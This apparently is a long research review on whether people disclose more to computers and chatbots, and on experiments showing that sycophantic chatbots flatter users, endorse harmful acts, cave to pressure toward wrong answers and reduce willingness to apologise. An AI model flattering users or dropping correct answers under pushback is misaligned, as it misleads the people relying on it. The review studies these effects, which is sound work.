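Richman and colleagues (1999) pooled studies of how much people adjust their answers to look good and found almost no difference between computer and paper questionnaires. This contradicts Weisband and Kiesler less than it seems to, because they also found only a small difference between computer and paper, and the effect was shrinking by the 1990s.

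### People who talk through a computer

*Reflecting on Connecting* (Ruppel, Gross and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies that compared conversations between people over a computer with conversations in person. People disclosed more about themselves in person. Both kinds of conversation involved another person, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Weisband and Kiesler found. Someone who types to a doctor can't see the doctor's sympathetic expression and may still worry about what the doctor thinks.

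The size of the difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure, whether they ran surveys or experiments, and whether people used text or video. In a survey, a woman may report telling people more in person only because she saves serious conversations for her sister and uses text messages to arrange lifts. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to type or to meet. In the experiment that Joinson and Paine describe, people who typed disclosed more than those who met, so the pooled result does not hold everywhere.

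| What people use | What it replaces | Who responds to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer form | Interviewer | Nobody | More disclosure on the computer (d = 0.62) |
| Computer form | Paper form | Nobody | Slightly more on the computer (d = 0.20), or almost no difference |
| Text or video conversation with a person | Conversation in person | A person | More disclosure in person |
| Chatbot, robot or animated interviewer | A person | A machine | Conflicting |

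The figure of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT. Unlike a form, a chatbot replies to an embarrassing answer, expresses sympathy and may ask for more. That could encourage people to go on, or make them feel that somebody is there after all.

### An empty room and a hidden observer

People can hold back in their answers because another person is in the room (mere presence) or because they think a person is observing their answers (mere belief). *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey method that separates the two. An interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although the interviewer is still in the room and they know that someone will read the answer later.

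The experiment by Gratch and colleagues covered the opposite situation, in which nobody is in the room but somebody may be watching. They recruited 239 adults through the classified advertising site Craigslist. Each one talked aloud with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who nodded, smiled and said that she was sorry to hear bad news. The experiment had four steps:

1. The experimenter told each participant one of two stories, chosen at random. In one, artificial intelligence controlled the woman. In the other, she was like a puppet, and a colleague in another room could see and hear the participant and choose what she said.
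2. Whichever story the participant heard, either software or a hidden operator controlled the woman. This made four groups, two of which had heard a false story.
3. The woman began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from. She then asked about symptoms, such as trouble sleeping, and ended with more cheerful questions, such as what the participant was most proud of.
4. Participants filled in questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement, about impression management and about how easy the system was to use. The impression management questions were indirect. They asked people whether they agreed with flattering claims about themselves, such as that they never regret their decisions.

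The researchers dropped 21 sessions in which the operator had found out which story the participant had heard. They also dropped everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked whether a human or a computer had controlled the interviewer. This left 154 people, 77 for each story. (In nine further sessions the automated system failed, and the researchers excluded those too.)

| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person | Really a computer | Really a person |
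|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgement | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Ease of use | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of judgement and less impression management. Whether a computer was really in control made no clear difference to either score. The automated version made more mistakes and people found it harder to use, but they were no more afraid of being judged. This is good evidence that the belief alone had an effect, because in every group the participant was alone in the room and saw the same woman on the screen.

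The effects were modest. The paper gives an effect size of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4, close to the 0.37 it gives for impression management. The exclusions also weaken the result. The researchers excluded roughly 60 people who did not believe the story they were told, because someone who does not believe a story cannot show the effect of believing it. But if disbelief was more common in one group than the other, excluding these people made the two groups no longer alike.

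A bigger limitation is that these questionnaires measured how people felt, not how much they told the interviewer, though one participant who had heard the puppet story did say, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." In a second report of the work, in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*, outside observers rated people who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose, and those people also showed their sadness more intensely, according to the abstract quoted by The Daily Dot. USC Today, the university's news site, overstated the findings when it reported that people were more honest about their symptoms if they thought no human was involved. Someone can seem willing to talk and still leave out the most important thing.

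The experiment compared a machine that seemed to have a human observer with one that did not. No participant met a human interviewer, so the experiment cannot show that people tell a machine more than they would tell a doctor. The result suggests that users would feel less safe with a chatbot after seeing a notice that a person may read the chat. The experiment did not test whether a person's mere presence has an effect. To test that, researchers would need to put someone in the room with half the participants while telling all of them that a human controlled the interviewer.

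### When people tell a human more

A later experiment also varied what people believed about their conversation partner, but got the opposite result. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people disclosed more when the researchers introduced a chatbot as a human. One of the researchers, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, had previously found that people meeting a robot or chatbot for the first time told it less than they told a human. He wanted to know whether the difference depended on a real person being there or only on the label, so the new experiment used conversations with no visible face or body.

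The two experiments gave the human different roles. For Gratch and colleagues' participants, the human was a stranger listening from another room while an animated woman did the talking, whereas Laban's participants talked with the human themselves. A hidden observer can judge people without offering them anything, but a conversation partner might understand and sympathise, which gives people a reason to say more. The researchers also measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more nervous with a human and still tell that person more.

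Alsaad and colleagues asked people to imagine a mental health consultation and found them least willing to confide in the chatbot, which is consistent with Laban's experiment. The researchers' explanation was that distrust outweighed people's relief at not being judged, but their figures show no such relief. Average disinhibition was 4.44 with the chatbot, 4.52 with the doctor by computer and 4.76 with the doctor in the room, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study also did not measure trust or concern about privacy, so distrust is only a possible explanation.

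Nobody in this study disclosed anything, so a low score may reflect a poor opinion of medical chatbots in general. The ratings of disinhibition and willingness had a correlation of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, which suggests that both questionnaires measured much the same attitude. Willingness did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the doctor by computer. This further weakens the comparison between them, which was already unclear because some participants thought the doctor was a machine.

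In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) reanalysed recordings from three of Laban's earlier laboratory experiments, with 114 participants in total. Each participant answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker, on subjects such as money, family and health. Chiang and colleagues note that people tend to share less with robots and other artificial agents than with humans in a single session. But when they used software to sort the answers into themes, they found no significant difference between the themes people raised with each of the three.

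This similarity is not very surprising, because the questions set the topic, and someone asked about money will talk about money to anyone. The biggest difference was in the first experiment, where 24 answers were about insufficient feedback from lecturers. Of these, 12% went to the robot, 42% to the person and 46% to the speaker, but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance.

Most of these questions were also fairly mild. A student who is happy to tell a researcher about her budget feels little embarrassment that a machine could remove, and she may prefer a listener who understands her. Other people may benefit more. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people with higher social anxiety felt less anxious and showed less tension when they expected to meet a robot instead of a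 person. An average over all participants can hide an effect like this, and socially anxious people are among those most likely to avoid asking a person for help.

### Amount, depth and honesty

Researchers use the word "disclosure" to mean several things. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, draws on social penetration theory, a 1973 account of how relationships form that separates the breadth of disclosure from its depth. Breadth is how many topics people cover, in how much detail and for how long, and depth is how personal the information is. The study measures disclosure with questionnaires and by detecting personal information in participants' messages, which helps because people may misjudge how much they have said.

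Honesty means that the information is true and complete. A man can write three paragraphs to a chatbot about his unhappy marriage and leave out that he is having an affair. To check honesty directly, researchers need an outside record, such as a blood test or a list of prescriptions. In experiments with forms, researchers often assume instead that people who admit more are being more honest, since few people invent shameful facts about themselves. This assumption is reasonable for a questionnaire about drug use but less safe for a conversation, where people may say what they think a friendly partner wants to hear.

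*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, cites a study by Rhim and colleagues in which people disclosed more to chatbots that were more conversational. But they also showed slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good, as the social-actor theory would predict.

People can also open up to a language model when they think they are talking to a human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) had 492 people hold online conversations based on a method for helping strangers become close quickly. Either people or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. Participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the language model than to the real people when the conversation turned to emotional subjects. They also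 disclosed more about themselves to the AI, according to a passage quoted in The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*.

The researchers think this happened because the language model disclosed more about itself. They scored the answers for self-disclosure with text analysis software, and the model's averaged 38.0 while the human ones averaged 32.3, though there were only 12 sets of answers to compare. People felt closer to partners who disclosed more, but this accounted for only about 6% of the variation in closeness. A language model has no childhood or broken friendships, so the personal details it shared were invented. Participants who knew their partner was an AI felt less close to it, though they still felt some closeness. The researchers suggest these participants were less motivated to take part.

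These participants seem to have opened up to return a confidence, as people do with each other, rather than because they thought a machine could not judge them. It is less clear whether self-disclosure has the same effect when it comes from a chatbot that is openly a machine. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes mixed findings on chatbots that talk about themselves. One encouraged users to share deeper thoughts and emotions over time, while another made deep disclosures but did not create intimacy.

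People may disclose less to a computer that shows a face. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people revealed less to a computerised counsellor that appeared as a talking face than to one that wrote text on the screen. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on how people interact with AI, also reports that people disclosed less in a counselling session when the chatbot had a visual cue. But in an unpublished experiment that Weisband and Kiesler mention, a small picture of the interviewer did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer did. A still picture may be easier to ignore than a talking face.

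The evidence on voices is thinner. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites one study suggesting that some people are more forthcoming by voice than on a web form, but notes that people may be more likely to round numbers when they speak. This could make answers about how many drinks they had last week less precise. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports on two automated telephone surveys that asked about personal finances, crime and violence. In the follow-up, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one, but only six, all in the second survey, said they were more comfortable with the AI. People who dislike talking to machines may well have hung up before the follow-up, and those who felt comfortable did not necessarily tell the truth.

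### A chatbot that promises to forget

ChatGPT can remember details from earlier conversations, but also offers a temporary chat that it forgets afterwards. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether people confide more in a chatbot that says it will forget them. The idea comes from how people sometimes tell a stranger on a train things they would keep from their friends.

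The researchers recruited 127 people in the United States for two short chats about a day apart. One chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation. The other called itself a companion who would remember, and it displayed the first chat above the second. Both chatbots asked the same questions. One chat was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other about harmless subjects such as music and cooking. Half the participants had the loneliness chat first.

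People whose first chat was about loneliness were more comfortable talking to the stranger (5.96 on a seven-point scale) than to the companion (5.20). Among people who had talked about music and cooking the day before, comfort did not differ significantly between the two, and they enjoyed the loneliness chat more with the companion (5.70 compared with 4.77). One user of the companion said that starting with books and music had made it easier to open up. Memory seems to put people off when a chatbot asks about painful subjects straight away, and to be more welcome once they have got used to it.

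The promise did not clearly change what people wrote. Their answers averaged 84 words with the stranger and 71 with the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-rated honesty was 6.58 out of 7 with the stranger and 6.45 with the companion. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the scale could hardly have shown an improvement, and someone who misleads a chatbot may not admit it in a questionnaire. In the comments, one user of the companion said they kept some answers about relationships vague, and another said they left out names and other identifying details. Both could still have rated themselves as honest, because everything they wrote may have been true.

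People who believed more strongly that chatbots could be intelligent also wrote less, by about seven words for each extra point on a seven-point scale. They may have felt that an intelligent chatbot was better able to judge them, or expected it to need less explanation. Fear of judgement is the less likely reason, because they also enjoyed the conversations more.

The stranger's promise to forget was not strictly true, because Cox and colleagues logged both groups' messages to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read them. The participants had no way to tell. A false promise to forget can make people just as comfortable as a true one, and someone who relies on it to talk about a crime or an illness could be badly hurt if the record comes out. Weisband and Kiesler similarly warned in 1996 that a false sense of privacy would give organisations an easy, cheap way to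 obtain sensitive information.

### Repeated conversations

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but people who confide in a chatbot may do so for months. Gratch and colleagues cite a study by Vardoulakis in which patients who talked to an animated character became more inclined over time to give answers that made them look good, while those who used a text-based system became less so. If this holds for current chatbots, people would become more candid with a text chatbot as they got used to it, but more guarded with one that has a face.

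Laban and colleagues studied unpaid carers, who look after a relative or friend and often have little support themselves. The carers talked online with the robot Pepper about everyday topics ten times over five weeks. As the weeks went by, they disclosed more and found the robot more social and comforting. They also felt less lonely and less stressed, and by the end they were more accepting of their role as carers.

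These carers had reasons for silence besides embarrassment. Carers often hide their worries to protect the person they look after, and they don't need to worry about upsetting a robot. But the study had no group of carers who talked to a person, such as a paid counsellor, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the robot and how much from being asked about their lives twice a week.

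## Experiments on flattering answers and on how carefully users check

People who confide in a chatbot may check its answers less carefully because the setting is private and unembarrassing. Flattering answers may also distort people's judgement in any setting. Several large experiments have tested the effects of flattery. The evidence on privacy is indirect, because none of the experiments described below varied how embarrassed or judged people felt and then measured how carefully they checked an answer or how often they accepted a wrong one.

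The two worries call for different remedies. If flattery is the whole problem, developers can train blunter chatbots without reducing users' privacy. But if privacy itself makes people check answers less carefully, they would be worse at catching mistakes from even the bluntest chatbot than from a person.

### Eleven models and the judgement of strangers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

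The researchers gave this material to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model then sorted the replies. The endorsement rate was the number of replies that explicitly approved of the user's action, divided by the number that explicitly approved or explicitly did not.

Human answers to the advice requests had an endorsement rate of 39%, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts, and their endorsement rate for the harmful statements was 47%.

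The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48 and 51, and a percentage increase from the forum's baseline of zero is undefined. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users' actions about 87% of the time, more than double the human rate.

The endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no side. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements produced a reply that counted, so explicit approval made up roughly one in ten of all replies to those statements. But a reply that helps with a plan without commenting on it may also come across as approval. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the findings held when they counted implicit approval too.

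Flattery of this kind can be hard to spot, because a user who expects flattery to sound like praise may mistake it for analysis. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

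Some of the 11 models are now old, but newer ones also tend to agree with users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini without giving it any special instructions. It agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where an impartial model would agree about 50% of the time. They also gave it 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. In 25% of them, it told each party that they were not in the wrong.

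### How flattery changed people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed the average ratings on seven-point scales.

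| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though nobody sent the messages.

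People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to come back to it with similar questions.

Flattery affected people's judgement of the quarrel about equally whether the replies were warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. Making a chatbot less friendly would therefore probably not reduce the harm if it still took the user's side.

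Labelling the reply as AI-written did not protect people from flattery either. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was a person trusted the writer more and thought the advice was better, but flattery shifted both groups' judgement by a similar amount.

This is also the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the effect of privacy. If people lower their guard because a machine cannot judge them, flattery should have worked better under the AI label, but it did not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that privacy lowers scrutiny, because participants were imagining somebody else's bad behaviour and had confessed nothing to the supposed adviser, so they had little reason to feel embarrassed under either label.

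Whether people believe the machine is impartial may matter more than the label. According to Stanford, participants considered the flattering and the critical AI equally objective. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. This fits the concern that people who confide in a machine because it seems impartial will question it less. But the researchers measured this belief and did not vary it, so some participants may have called the reply objective because it had already persuaded them.

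### Comparison with a neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, which makes their results harder to interpret. Criticism that made people feel guilty would have produced a difference between the two groups even if flattery had no effect. They had considered adding a neutral reply, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, and added a second step to remove any leftover validation from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that part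 of the gap in their experiments was an effect of criticism.

Which comparison is more useful depends on what the user would have done without the AI. If a man would have told his brother about the quarrel and heard that he was being unfair, the comparison with criticism is about right. Someone too ashamed to tell anyone should be compared with people who kept their quarrel to themselves, but neither study included such people.

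In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that the chatbot's agreement could do some harm.

People with the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than people with either of the other two chatbots, which suggests they scrutinized it less. But they were no more certain of their own views than the neutral group. They seem to have been more willing to follow the advice because they liked the conversations.

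They also came to see the chatbot as more of an alternative to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between how inclined they were to ask close friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. These effects are small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or fade.

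A separate experiment with 592 people bears more directly on oversight. After one conversation about a personal problem, those who had used the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (d = 0.26). They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). A woman who feels this way may never mention the problem to the sister who would have objected to her plan. The researchers did not find out whether participants later discussed the problem with someone close to them.

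### How training on preferences produces flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, those answers score higher and the chatbot learns to agree. Naveed and Fain cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that human preference data can favour such answers even when they are no more truthful.

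A slight preference for flattery among raters can make a model flatter users much more often, even if no rater wants it to. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters choose the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons between answers that are otherwise equally good. In a common version of the method, the difference between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by *e* to the power of 0.2 / *β*, where *β* is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If *β* is 0.1, a model that flattered users half the time before training will do so about 88% of the time afterwards. Real answers differ in many other ways, which this example ignores.

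Some users do want a flattering chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and then choose which one to continue with. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

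Naveed and Fain studied what users think of a chatbot that doesn't give in to pushback without good reason. They instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and also tested a default version without such instructions. The objective version was instructed to be respectful but keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards wrong answers. Separately, 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

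| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | Discussions in which the user's confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

Users rated the objective version lowest for respect, at 3.66 out of 5 against 4.47 for the strongly flattering one, and they were also less satisfied with it. They trusted it less than the default version. A company that relied on these ratings would drop the version that best resisted pressure. But users rated the two flattering versions no higher than the default, so a company would gain little by adding more flattery. The instructions changed both agreement and manner, so users may have disliked how the objective version disagreed more than the disagreement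 itself.

About the same number of people changed their opinions with every version. Confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the default, possibly because disagreement made people reconsider, but the overall difference between versions was uncertain after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Policy questions may also be a poor guide to shameful ones, because few people need a chatbot to reassure them about their views on topics such as plastic bags.

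Flattery can also make people worse at a task with a right answer. Naveed and Fain describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which flattering help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions about a technical problem. This is more direct evidence of reduced scrutiny than a change in how people feel about a quarrel, because an outsider can check whether the novices are wrong.

### Perry's defence of friction

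Science published the study with a commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), by Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Explaining her argument in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she said, "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." In her view, other people's reactions teach us how to fit into the social world, and those who get distorted feedback gradually lose the ability to find their way in it.

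On this view, a man who tells a friend that he shouted at his daughter learns something from the friend's expression before the friend gives any advice. He also learns that he may have to account for what he does. A chatbot could give him the same advice and even criticise him, but he would not have to face it again next week.

The experiments support only part of Perry's argument. They show that flattery can make people less willing to apologise, but nobody has followed users for long enough to see whether they become worse at handling conflict. The experiments also did not test Perry's broader point that, if people learn from the discomfort of facing someone, even an honest chatbot would deprive them of that chance to learn.

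Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to Science about the study. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that people are also likely to flatter each other. Strangers on Reddit lose nothing by telling someone he behaved badly, but that person's friends may value the friendship too much to say so. If Meng is right, Cheng and colleagues' comparison makes ordinary human advice look more honest than it is. Meng also warned that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic and be harder to use, which could drive people away.

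Cheng and colleagues responded to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* by defending the comparison with strangers, arguing that people often treat AI as a neutral outside opinion. They got similar results using judgements from paid online workers. They accepted that friends might answer differently, but said it was unclear whether this would widen or narrow the gap. A friend may flatter more than a stranger, but may also have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

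People disagree more widely about the right standard. The ethics statement of *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the choice of whose judgements an assistant should match as an open question that probably depends on context. Reddit users' votes do not represent every culture's idea of a good apology.

Another difficulty for Perry's argument is that the prospect of being judged keeps some people from asking at all. Freeland Fisher makes a related point in *Withholding and withstanding judgment in the age of AI*, though she was not replying to Perry. She writes that young people feel judged when they talk to adults about AI, which makes a flattering chatbot look like a safe alternative. She adds that parents face a dilemma, because helping their children so often involves judging them.

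People can learn from friction only if they encounter it, so the 150 people in the earlier invented example who would never ask a person learn nothing from a pharmacist's raised eyebrow. Perry's argument applies best to the 250 who feel some embarrassment but would still have asked someone, because they are the ones who lose a conversation with a person when they switch to a chatbot.

### Expecting to justify a decision

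Most of the support for the idea that privacy lowers scrutiny comes from research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins summarises findings by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that accountability can reduce some biases and lead people to think in more complex ways. Wilkins also cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability improved performance.

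Those three researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's prompts instead of looking for information. It leads people to miss problems because the computer did not report them, or to follow wrong instructions without checking them against other information.

An older report for NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*, shows how strong this tendency can be. In one experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights with instruments they knew were always accurate. Half of them also had a computerised aid they knew could make mistakes. When the aid failed to report six events, the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

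Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Even so, students who used the aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. A chatbot could similarly leave people better informed overall but more likely to miss the mistakes it makes.

Asking a person might make people check their reasoning more carefully, as accountability does. A woman who plans to tell her doctor she wants to stop taking her antidepressants can expect the doctor to ask why. She may go over her reasons beforehand, remember what happened the last time she stopped, and notice that one of her reasons is weak. If she asks a chatbot, she doesn't have to prepare, and she can accept the first answer that suits her without explaining it to anyone.

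However, there are several reasons to doubt that these findings carry over to chatbots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

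Working with a partner did not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 96 students working in pairs made about as many errors as 48 working alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect, and neither did showing the word "verify" beside each one. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to report. The result shows that another person's presence is not enough to prevent these errors, although a co-pilot who shares the work is different from a doctor who asks for reasons.

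The students also had accurate instruments to check, unlike someone at home with chest pain. Being accountable also differs from being embarrassed. A patient desperate to end a humiliating conversation may agree with whatever the doctor suggests, and check less than he would alone at his computer. Joinson's view that people who type unseen become more aware of their own thoughts is consistent with their checking more carefully when alone.

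### Lay people with medical questions

A large trial shows how well ordinary people use a chatbot's medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which Nature Medicine published in February 2026, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The trial worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.
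2. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.
3. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the four groups.

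When given the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

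Part of the problem was that people told the chatbot too little. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The participants had the whole case in front of them and no reason to be embarrassed, since the illness was not theirs. They probably left facts out because they did not know which ones mattered. A doctor can often fix that by asking questions, but removing embarrassment will not.

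People also often failed to pick out the correct parts of the answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but about half of those correct suggestions never reached the user's final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

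Some of the chatbots' mistakes were hard for a single user to notice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation. Other mistakes were easier to catch, such as when another chatbot gave a British participant part of an American telephone number and recommended the Australian emergency number.

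A few users checked what the chatbot told them. One withheld some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But another user justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Nobody in the trial consulted a doctor, so it does not show that people check a chatbot less carefully than they would check a doctor. The control group did better at naming conditions, but privacy cannot explain this because most of them also worked unobserved. Search results may force people to compare sources, while a chatbot gives them a finished answer, but the trial did not test this explanation.

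The models also date from 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge, and one that asks better questions could recover some of the missing facts. Higher test scores alone may not help much, since the old models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when given the full details. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so tests without real users would have made the chatbots look much safer than they were.

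### Few vulnerable participants

Bean and colleagues matched their participants to the British adult population, so some were probably old, ill or isolated. But all were well enough to complete an online study, and they were dealing with an invented illness. The researchers acknowledge that the trial left out the urgency and stress people feel when the symptoms are their own. Someone with a real bleed on the brain may be in too much pain to describe it clearly or read a long answer.

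The experiments on flattery have a similar gap. Cheng and colleagues' participants were 38 on average, and the researchers had them recall conflicts with fairly low stakes to avoid distressing them. Personality and attitudes to AI did not account for flattery's effects, and the researchers concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. But we can't infer from this how strongly flattery affects a frightened teenager or someone having a psychotic episode.

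Ibrahim and colleagues looked for stronger effects among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and did not find any. This is some evidence against the idea that flattery mainly affects lonely people. But a participant with few friends who completes 12 scheduled conversations is probably coping better than many isolated people who rely on a chatbot every night.

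## Surveys and interviews on who uses AI to avoid judgement

Few participants in the experiments had a problem they were truly ashamed of. Surveys and interviews can reach people who have such a problem and already ask chatbots about it. These people can say why they chose a chatbot and what they did afterwards, but they can only guess what they would have done without one.

### Three surveys of American adults

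Two large American surveys on AI and embarrassing health questions each reported a figure of 18%. The match is a coincidence, because the surveys used different questions and their percentages are of different groups.

The polling company Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025 for West Health, a group of nonprofit organisations that works on healthcare costs. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), 18% of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days did so because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 18% of all adults had used a chatbot to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. That is about half of the 34% who had used chatbots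 for at least one of the eight health reasons listed in the survey.

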